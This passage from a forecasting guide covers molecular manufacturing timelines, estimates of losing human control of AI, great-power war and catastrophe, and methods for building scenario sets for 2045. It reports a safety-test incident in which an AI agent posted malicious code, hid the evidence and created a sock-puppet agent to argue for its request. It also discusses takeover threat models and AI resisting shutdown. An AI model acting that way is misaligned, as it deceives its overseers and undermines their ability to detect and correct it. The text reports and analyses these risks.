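The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee therefore left open whether molecular manufacturing is feasible and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

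### Dates that came too early

At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler how long molecular manufacturing would take. Drexler said that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. The table compares this and other predictions with what happened. The later predictions come from a database at Elon University, the Foresight Institute's *Zyvex liaison offers a view of nanotech future*, Treder's *CRN at Five Years Old* (2008), the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), and *The slow road to digital matter*.

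| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992 | Large-scale applications by 2007 would not be surprising | None |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices around 2015, with a million supercomputers in a pocket | A 2015 phone had roughly the power of a few 1993 supercomputers |
| Rocky Angelucci of Zyvex, a company founded to build an assembler, 2001 | First prototype assembler likely by 2011–2021 | None |
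| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), 2003 | Possible by 2010, likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | Did not arrive |
| Chris Phoenix of CRN, 2003 | "Very little doubt" that it will arrive within three decades | Open until 2033 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | "Full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 | Did not arrive |

If CRN's "almost certainly" meant 95%, its forecast for 2020 gets a Brier penalty of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. By 2008 CRN had moved its dates back by about five years, so after five years it still expected the technology to be about as far away. Treder, one of its founders, was nevertheless encouraged that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so". But forecasters' views can converge without laboratory progress, and he cited no survey of what those scientists thought.

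Drexler's reasons for optimism help explain the errors. He argued that there were several routes to molecular manufacturing, that each would bring rewards along the way, and that the final result would be too valuable for people not to pursue. Several routes help less if they all lead to the same obstacle. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of producing basic molecular tools. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. But if turning those tools into a general-purpose factory has a 20% chance of working, whichever route produced them, the overall chance is about 15%.

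The rewards for intermediate steps also gave researchers little incentive. Snodin thinks the first steps have few commercial uses, and guesses that only $10–100 million a year goes to work aimed fairly directly at molecular manufacturing. Researchers could earn more money and recognition from ordinary nanotechnology. CRN later published eight scenarios, one of which included this problem. In the excerpt in Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, sensors and electronics flourished while the original goal "fell by the wayside". Even in that scenario, structures with billions of precisely placed atoms were almost commonplace by 2018.

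Some optimistic forecasts are harder to grade because they were conditional. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2014 and 2015 that molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Neither condition was met, so its absence today doesn't prove them wrong. Whether anyone would pay for the work was a more important question for readers of the forecast than the ten-year timeline.

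### The nearest routes

The "soft" route starts with biological molecules that fold into useful shapes. Researchers have made rapid progress in designing them, partly thanks to AI tools that also help develop medicines. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and in 2025 his group reported working enzymes designed from scratch. Other researchers fold DNA into chosen shapes, and in 2022 a German-led team built a rotary motor from DNA.

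These are possible components of a factory, but the next step is to get one structure to place building blocks where a program specifies. Drexler has suggested a printer that works in liquid. Its head would move about a nanometre at a time and expose the spots where the next blocks should attach. Snodin wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had demonstrated this kind of assembly using large protein structures. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) still presents a molecular printer as a proposal. The physicist Richard Jones doubts that soft machines could build the hard, dry ones in Drexler's factory, though he can't rule it out.

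The "hard" route uses the tip of a scanning probe microscope to move atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Structures like that hold together only at extremely low temperatures, but by 2004 Australian researchers could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor built around a handful of such atoms.

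This precision is impressive, but it is a long way from mass production. Even at Drexler's target of a million operations a second, a single device placing one atom per operation would take almost 700 million years to assemble one gram of silicon. Finishing in three hours would require about two trillion devices working at once. The hard route therefore depends on extremely small devices that can build copies of themselves, and nobody has come close to making them.

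*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes the field as at an early stage, with mostly specialised uses. People who follow it closely would probably have years of warning before a working factory appeared, unless a secret project or advanced AI greatly sped up progress.

### Published probabilities

Ben Snodin, who has a relevant PhD and had spent about nine months studying the subject, published the most useful estimates. He gives a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, and a 5–25% chance that the narrower version based on Drexler's machinery is. If the technology is possible, his median estimate for its arrival is 2110. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's 2013 guess of 100 to 300 years.

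Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040, the sum of two parts. The first is a 1–2% chance that it arrives without transformative AI coming first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is the chance that it arrives after such AI:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (someone then develops it by 2040) = 3%

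Snodin calls these numbers "very made up" and unstable, so the structure of the calculation is more useful than the total. The 16% is a 2022 guess that is now far too low, given recent progress in AI. The 1–2% is now too high because it includes the chance that transformative AI doesn't come first, and that chance has fallen.

### Making the forecast conditional on AI

Snodin's last two numbers imply a 20% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 if transformative AI arrives before then. It would be a mistake to multiply that by the 85% chance, estimated earlier, that AI will be able to automate most AI research by 2045, because AI could do that without being transformative. AI may also design a molecular factory long before laboratories can measure its error rates and make it work. On the other hand, the five extra years to 2045 raise the chance.

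As an illustration, consider futures in which AI automates most AI research. Suppose there is a 40% chance that molecular manufacturing is possible and, if it is, a 25% chance that AI helps someone develop it by 2045. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that it is developed with AI's help by then.

| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of molecular manufacturing by 2045 in it | Contribution to the total |
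|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate most AI research by 2045 | 85% | 10% | 8.5% |
| It cannot | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

The total is about 9%. Almost all of it depends on the 10% estimate, which is the least certain number in the table. If that estimate were 3%, the total would be about 3%, and if it were 30%, the total would be about 26%. Lowering the chance of AI research automation from 85% to 70% reduces the total only to about 8%. A forecaster should therefore spend more time on what AI could do for molecular manufacturing than on refining when AI will arrive. Splitting the first row by date would also help, since AI that arrives in 2043 would have only two years to solve the problem.

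The 9% total is safe to quote alone, but not to combine with other forecasts as if they were independent. Multiplying it by the 15% chance of a future without research automation would give a 1.3% chance of both molecular manufacturing and no research automation, more than four times the 0.3% in the table. If molecular factories exist in 2045, there is about a 97% chance, on these numbers, that AI can also automate most AI research, so a scenario with the factories but without such AI needs an unusually good explanation.

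Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, describes a web tool with the same weakness. It generates random futures from a list of possible developments but treats those developments as independent. He suggests generating five years at a time and revising the remaining probabilities after each step. If advanced AI appears in one step, the user can raise the probability of molecular manufacturing in the next. The same method works for other technologies that depend on AI, such as drugs that slow ageing.

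## Estimating human control, war and catastrophe

A world with cures for most diseases and an economy many times today's size could be a good or a terrible place to live, depending largely on whether people keep control of very capable AI, whether a few people or states hold that control, and whether the great powers cooperate, compete or fight. Forecasters have no long statistical record to extend for any of these questions, so they rely on arguments, a few recent events and the estimates of people who disagree widely.

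### Whether people keep control

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the usual method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it.

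Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Both men worry about how companies train AI. Training rewards AI for scoring well on measures that only approximate what people want. As AI improves, it finds more ways to score well without doing what people intended, and its work becomes harder to check.

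*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's main example. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The case shows that an agent will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence of a coming takeover, because people had set the task and discovered what the agent had done.

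*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) takes the most pessimistic position. It argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. It therefore predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Because the conclusion needs all four steps, someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at 66%. At 70% each, it falls to 24%. Christiano is less pessimistic. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, but he hopes AI will help find one that works.

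Later that month, the psychologist Steven Pinker published a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It criticises *AI 2027* and its co-author Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker had argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Hinton starts from nearly the same premise, that being intelligent and wanting what people want are different things, but draws the opposite conclusion. In his book, Pinker relied on engineers to choose an AI's goals sensibly and test the results, whereas Hinton doubts that training produces the goals engineers choose. The GitHub incident supports Hinton on this narrower point about training.

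Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts a sudden takeover for a different reason, which is that AI agents are still too unreliable. He expects that protection to fade as people rebuild their work around AI, and he worries more about this change than about a rebellion. In a forecast of 2045, this slower route deserves at least as much attention as a sudden takeover, because officials who need AI to run the pension system or the air defences cannot really switch it off.

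### How many people or states control it

If people keep control, it still matters which people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A government that replaced most of them with AI would need far less consent. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. An AI that could seize power for itself could presumably also seize it for whoever controlled the AI.

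A feedback loop in AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI then makes the company's research ten times as fast, those six months amount to five years of progress at the old rate. The rival may speed up too, but only six months later, and until then the leader has capabilities nobody else can match.

If AI companies slowed down for safety, a thief could use research stolen from them to race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. A capable intelligence service could presumably do better. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until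 they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

Good security against the theft of AI technology makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it also helps the leader remain the only one at the frontier. Poor security spreads the technology, which makes a single ruler less likely and a race more likely. In 2045, frontier AI seems more likely to be held by a few states than by one or many, because rich states can steal it from each other while the cost of chips and electricity keeps most others out.

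### Cooperation, competition or war

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs. The American announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for AI, so it isn't evidence that either government expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

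Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and still disagreed about international AI rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

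Optimists can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks, and limited their long-range missiles nine years later. If AI followed the same timetable, binding limits would come in about 2035, possibly after AI had automated its own research. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on missiles, whose silos can be counted. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario discussed later, includes a treaty that tries to solve this problem. Others expect a long competition without a treaty or a war, in which talks, export controls and spying continue together, roughly as they do today.

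The third possibility is war. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI would have a reason to attack before that happened. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, ended in 1953. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, puts the chance of 19 more years without such a war after 73 at (73 + 1)/(73 + 19 + 1), or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of a great-power war by the end of 2045. Another common starting assumption puts the chance of war at 11%.

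Both figures depend on the next two decades being similar to the last seven. AI might make a first strike more tempting, or it might make governments better informed and more careful. A central estimate of 15% seems reasonable, with more of that probability in the years when one side appears to be pulling ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of global catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and then debated in mixed groups, revising their forecasts along the way. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the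 others would forecast. It also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts, from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

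| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Any catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| | Experts | – | – | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
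| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Any extinction | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| | Experts | – | – | 6% |

The groups agreed most about nuclear war and least about AI. The nuclear figures imply roughly a 1.5% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, about a tenth of the 15% estimated above for a great-power war. Most great-power wars would therefore presumably kill less than a tenth of humanity.

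Participants who doubted the risk from AI argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that AI might try to stop people from shutting it down, that competition would push people to hand over critical systems, and that AI might need to succeed only once. Several of the sceptical arguments are about killing people rather than ruling them. If AI systems governed the world in 2045 and everyone was still alive, that would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, so its forecasts are a poor substitute for an estimate of human control.

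Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants were rewarded for persuasion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. The format may also have contributed. Some participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

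The experts were also a skewed sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but this only weakly supports the low estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another and they are a fairly small social group.

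### What the first results show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
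| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as "no change".

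The superforecasters' misses on AI do undermine their view of how soon advanced AI will arrive, which is one input to their long-run estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the median chance of extinction by 2100 among the superforecasters who replied was 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI with no such assumption. The experts' figures were 6% and 2%. Faster AI should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold, but the experts' estimate is still six times as high when both groups assume AGI. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about what AGI would do.

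The resolved questions cannot settle that part of the dispute because they cover only two or three years and include no catastrophes. Someone can also underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right that people will keep AI under control. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so the better short-run forecasters, as a group, did not lean toward either side.

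Plausible estimates of the chance that humans lose control of AI range very widely. Quadrupling the superforecasters' 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 gives about 3%, but this leaves out takeovers without mass death. Christiano's estimate is 50% within three years, but it assumes that nobody slows down. A rough central estimate is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2045, people in most of the world will be unable to overrule the AI their governments rely on. Anyone using that number should also report how much informed people disagree about it.

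### Adding up risk over twenty years

By the formula used earlier for repeated risks, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year gives a twenty-year chance of

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%

A 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year gives a chance of about 9.5% over twenty years. This is slightly less than 20 × 0.5%, or 10%, because only the first catastrophe counts. Hinton once suggested telling governments that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within twenty years, which implies about the same yearly rate.

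The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous. That may be adequate for asteroids, but it is a poor model of AI, because the danger may peak while AI systems are rapidly overtaking people and nobody has tested ways of controlling them. The AI experts' medians follow this pattern, implying a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.04% before 2030, 0.24% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% after that. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls a period of heightened risk like this a "time of perils".

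The next table compares a constant risk with one concentrated in three years. The twenty-year total is the same.

| | Constant risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0.5% | 3% in years 3 to 5, 0.05% in the others |
| Risk over 20 years | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Risk in the first 5 years | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Risk in the last 15 years, if the first 5 go well | 7.2% | 0.7% |

A safety measure that takes six years to introduce could still prevent most of the risk under the constant model, but little of it under the concentrated model. Under the concentrated model, if no catastrophe has happened by year 6, a forecaster should cut the estimate of the remaining risk to less than a tenth of the original total. If advanced AI arrives later than expected, the dangerous years also come later, and the twenty-year total falls only if some of them come after 2045.

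It is also a mistake to apply a forecast for one unusual year to every later year. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover over the next year at about 10%. Compounding this over the 19 years to 2045 would give 86%, a figure he has not endorsed. The later yearly risk could be much lower if the world gets through the transition with working methods of control.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate also affects the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that there is no danger and a 5% chance that the risk is 10% every year. The average risk for the first year is 0.5%, but the risk over twenty years is 5% × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 4.4%, less than half of what a constant yearly risk of 0.5% would give. The total is lower because each safe year makes it more likely that there was no danger.

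### Why leaving out the bad outcomes biases the forecast

The earlier ranges for population and life expectancy in 2045 assume no catastrophe. This assumption makes it easier to estimate one variable at a time, but if every scenario keeps it, the set will include only worlds where things went fairly well.

Suppose loss of human control has a 20% chance and a great-power war 15%. The chance of at least one is about 32% if they are independent, and somewhat less if the same race for AI tends to cause both. If that chance is 30%, a set of scenarios that leaves both out and scales its orderly scenarios up to total 100% will overstate the probability of each orderly scenario by about 43%. A scenario that should have a probability of 28% will be given 40%. The set's average forecasts of income and health will also be too high.

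Forecasters have little incentive to correct this. Clients rarely ask for a scenario in which their organisation no longer exists, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to penalise forecasters who had ignored the possibility. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and note that preparations for harder scenarios often help in easier ones.

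A scenario writer can also make the opposite mistake of describing disaster too specifically. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. A reader who finds the drones absurd may dismiss the much broader possibility that people will lose control in some other way, perhaps without anyone being killed.

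## Choosing the variables that matter and building a set of scenarios

The outcomes estimated so far can combine in too many ways for anyone to write or read a scenario for each. Five drivers with three possible states each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and a user can compare perhaps half a dozen scenarios. The forecaster therefore has to decide which differences need separate scenarios and which can be details within one.

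### The Shell tradition and the two-by-two grid

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into military planning in the 1950s, and companies adopted them after the oil company Shell used them in the early 1970s. Shell's planners prepared several scenarios, including one in which oil-producing states restricted supply and another in which no crisis happened and growth continued. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026) that when the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario of disruption.

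Abdelwahed and colleagues also list what planners usually want from a scenario. It should be possible, free of contradictions and relevant to the user's decision, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than be variations on one story. Challenging expectations suits a planner who wants managers to break a habit. But if planners will assign probabilities to the scenarios, the set also has to include the future most people expect.

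Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell, and his colleagues at the consultancy Global Business Network later popularised a quick way to build a set:

1. List the forces that could affect the user's decision.
2. Rate each one for how much it matters and how uncertain it is.
3. Choose two that rate highly on both, and describe two extremes of each.
4. Cross them to make a grid of four cells, and write a story for each cell.

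The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which looks ahead to 2055, includes a grid of this kind. One axis runs from a world where states hold most of the power to one where they share it with companies, large cities and criminal groups. The other runs from cooperation to competition. The four cells are multilateralism (states cooperate), multipolarity (states form rival blocs), a network of actors (states and others cooperate) and fragmentation (states and others compete).

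A group can build such a grid in a day and remember it afterwards, but it leaves out everything that doesn't fit on two axes. The ministry had identified six drivers and 22 trends, almost all of which influence each other. One of the trends is a growing dependence on automation and AI, but the grid doesn't show how fast that dependence grows. It would therefore put a world in which states jointly manage superintelligence in the same cell as one in which they jointly manage fishing.

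The ministry warns that no real future will match a cell exactly, so it added five "pathways" to different world orders. A pathway can describe the sequence of events that leads to an outcome, which a cell leaves out. In one pathway, trade wars and a race for resources lead to a devastating regional war, after which the world retreats from globalisation.

### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s as a way to search through every possible solution to a problem, such as the design of a jet engine. Scenario builders use it as follows:

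1. Choose the drivers and list the possible states of each.
2. Compare each state with every state of the other drivers, and strike out pairs that can't occur together.
3. List the combinations that contain no struck pair.
4. Pick a few survivors that differ a lot from each other, or group similar ones.

Checking pairs of states takes much less work than checking whole futures. Five drivers with three states each form ten pairs of drivers, and each of those has nine pairs of states, which makes 90 pairs to check. With ten drivers, there would be 405 pairs to check but 59,049 whole futures.

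The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has documented well how it chose the variables for *The future of AI*, its set of five scenarios. It began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It removed those that act mainly through other factors, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly result from other factors, such as job losses. It phrased the remaining nine as yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed on binding limits on AI. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

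The Centre describes four rules for striking combinations out:

- A strategic AI race between the United States and China is unrealistic unless AI can speed up AI research in this way.
- If AI can't do that, it matters less whether anyone knows how to make highly capable AI share its developer's goals, so the futures in which nobody knows can go.
- Futures in which anyone can download powerful models but no large-scale misuse follows are less relevant to policy.
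- Without a treaty, one developer can't be a clear front-runner while the American lead over China is narrow.

These rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre reduced these to about ten storylines by grouping similar futures and choosing those it considered most relevant, so much of the narrowing depended on judgement. It then asked 20 experts for comments and changed the set in response to some of the comments. For example, the Centre had assumed that an AI race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, and it added an ending in which the rivalry continues without acute conflict.

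Because the Centre published its rules, others can check them for mistakes. The rule about front-runners excludes too much. The Centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year and a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead, it would be a clear front-runner, and the American lead, being negative, would be less than a year. The rule therefore excludes Chinese dominance without any argument that it is unlikely. The rule about races is also doubtful, because governments might race to be the first to automate research.

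The Centre left out a scenario in which models are widely available but not misused, "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the set small and useful. That is reasonable because the Centre chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios. In a forecast, however, leaving out a scenario because it is uninteresting does not make it less likely, so the forecaster should merge it into a similar one instead.

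Abdelwahed and colleagues point out another weakness of the method. A combination of states describes an end point but not the events that led to it.

### Working back from an end state

Backcasting, a common tool for prescriptive scenarios, can supply those events. Energy analysts developed it in the 1970s, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson named it in 1982. The forecaster describes a world in 2045, asks what must have been true five years earlier, and repeats the question for each earlier step until reaching the present.

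Suppose machines do nearly all the work in the chosen end state, and this takes two billion capable robots in 2045. If the number of robots doubles every year, there must be about two million of them in 2035. If doubling takes two years, there must be more than 60 million in 2035, which would require an enormous industry within nine years. So this end state probably depends on robot numbers doubling about once a year for a decade, and a scenario writer would have to explain how that happened.

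A determined writer can use backcasting to find a path to almost any end state, and the path then makes that end state seem more likely than it is. Backcasting therefore works best as a test of scenarios that came from another method. If every path to a scenario needs a step that nobody can make believable, forecasters should drop the scenario.

### Five drivers for 2045

The following example uses five drivers from the earlier estimates. Each driver's states have checkable definitions and do not overlap.

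| Driver | Lowest or most cooperative state | Middle state | Highest or most extreme state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | **Slow:** AI can't do most AI research without people by the end of 2045 | **Fast:** it can, but superintelligence does not exist before 2040 | **Explosive:** superintelligence exists before 2040 |
| Diffusion | **Low:** in 2045, machines do less than a quarter of the kinds of work people did in 2025 | **Partial:** a quarter to three quarters | **Near-total:** more than three quarters |
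| Human control | **Shared:** people in most of the world can overrule the AI their governments rely on, and no single group dominates | **Concentrated:** people can overrule it, but one group has AI that nobody else can resist | **Lost:** people in most of the world can't overrule it |
| Great-power relations | **Cooperation:** no war, and binding limits on AI are in force in 2045 | **Competition:** no war and no such limits | **War:** great powers fight a full-scale war before the end of 2045 |
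| Permission for biotechnology | **Strict:** trials and review of a typical new drug take seven years or more | **Eased:** two to seven years | **Open:** less than two years |

The biotechnology driver measures the approval of drugs because edited or selected embryos will have grown into very few adults by 2045.

### Ranking the drivers

The forecaster can find out which drivers matter most by starting from a central case and changing one driver at a time. The central case has fast AI, partial diffusion, shared control, competition and eased approval. Suppose the forecaster expects it to lead to world output of 220 in 2045 (2025 = 100) and a life expectancy of 78 years. The table shows illustrative guesses of how much those two figures would change if one driver took each of its other states.

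| Driver changed | World output | Width of range | Life expectancy | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 170–390 | 220 | 77–79 | 2 years |
| Pace of AI | 180–320 | 140 | 77–80 | 3 years |
| Great-power relations | 160–230 | 70 | 76–78 | 2 years |
| Human control | 200–240 | 40 | 74–79 | 5 years |
| Permission for biotechnology | 215–225 | 10 | 76–82 | 6 years |

The ranking of the drivers depends on the outcome being forecast. Permission for biotechnology ranks last for economic output but first for life expectancy, so a trade ministry and a pension fund should build different sets of scenarios. Human control ranks only fourth for output, because an economy can be productive whether or not humans run it, but it ranks first for who governs. A forecaster should rank the drivers separately for each outcome the user cares about, and keep any driver that ranks near the top for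 an important one.

Changing one driver at a time also misses combined effects. In the table, explosive AI alone adds 100 to output and near-total diffusion alone adds 170, so adding both gains to the baseline gives 490. But if the two together led to ten years of ordinary growth followed by ten years of 18% growth, output would reach about 670. For this reason, it helps to change the top two or three drivers together as well.

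A driver can also matter because it changes the others. Explosive AI progress could make a war or a loss of control more likely, but the table can't show this because it holds those drivers fixed. The UK Ministry of Defence rates how strongly each of its trends influences the others, and advises planners to watch these interactions as well as the trends that are important and uncertain in themselves. If we count such interactions, the pace of AI is probably the most important driver in the example, although diffusion has a larger direct effect on output.

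### From 243 combinations to six scenarios

Of the 90 pairs of states, five seem implausible enough to strike out:

- **Slow AI and near-total diffusion.** If AI still needs people to do most AI research, it is unlikely to be doing more than three quarters of all other work.
- **Slow AI and concentrated control.** Without a feedback loop in research, a six-month lead stays a six-month lead, and rivals can copy or steal their way to the frontier.
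- **Slow AI and open approval.** Regulators would probably need far more effective drugs before approving a typical one within two years, and discovering those drugs would probably take AI that can do research.
- **Lost control and cooperation.** Governments can't enforce binding limits on AI that they are unable to overrule.
- **Lost control and low diffusion.** Governments come to depend on AI by using it widely, and AI that had seized power would probably take over more of the work.

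Ruling out these pairs reduces the 243 combinations to 148. Lost control and cooperation nearly contradict each other by definition. The case for excluding slow AI with open approval is weaker because it rests on a guess about regulators. A reader who disagrees with that guess can restore the pair, which would add only eight combinations.

Some pairs of outcomes that seem inconsistent should stay in the set. Slow AI progress could occur alongside a loss of control, because officials may be unable to run a country without their AI systems even if people still design them. Cooperation could occur alongside concentrated control if a treaty confined the most advanced AI to a single joint project.

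Explosive AI with low diffusion stays in the set only when combined with cooperation. By 2045 superintelligence would have existed for more than five years, and rival states would have strong reasons to use it. It is hard to see diffusion staying low unless a treaty kept superintelligence out of use. This rule removes another 12 combinations and leaves 136.

A list of 136 futures is still far too long, so the next step is to group them. In a forecast mainly about the economy and who governs, permission for biotechnology can be a detail within each scenario, which leaves 48 combinations of the other four drivers. We can group these by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first yes: have people lost control, has there been a great-power war, and does one group dominate? Futures where all three answers are no can then be divided by the pace of AI and its diffusion.

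| Scenario | What defines it | Combinations, out of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Out of human hands | People in most of the world can't overrule the AI their governments rely on | 28 |
| After the war | People have kept control, but the great powers have fought | 34 |
| One winner | No great-power war, but one group has AI that nobody else can resist | 33 |
| People still lead | Shared control, no great-power war, slow AI | 8 |
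| Held back | Shared control, no great-power war, fast or explosive AI, low or partial diffusion | 21 |
| Machine economy | Shared control, no great-power war, fast or explosive AI, near-total diffusion | 12 |

Every surviving combination belongs to exactly one scenario, so the scenarios' probabilities can add up to 100%. Because of the order of the questions, a future with both a war and a loss of control counts as "Out of human hands", so "After the war" must have a lower probability than war itself.

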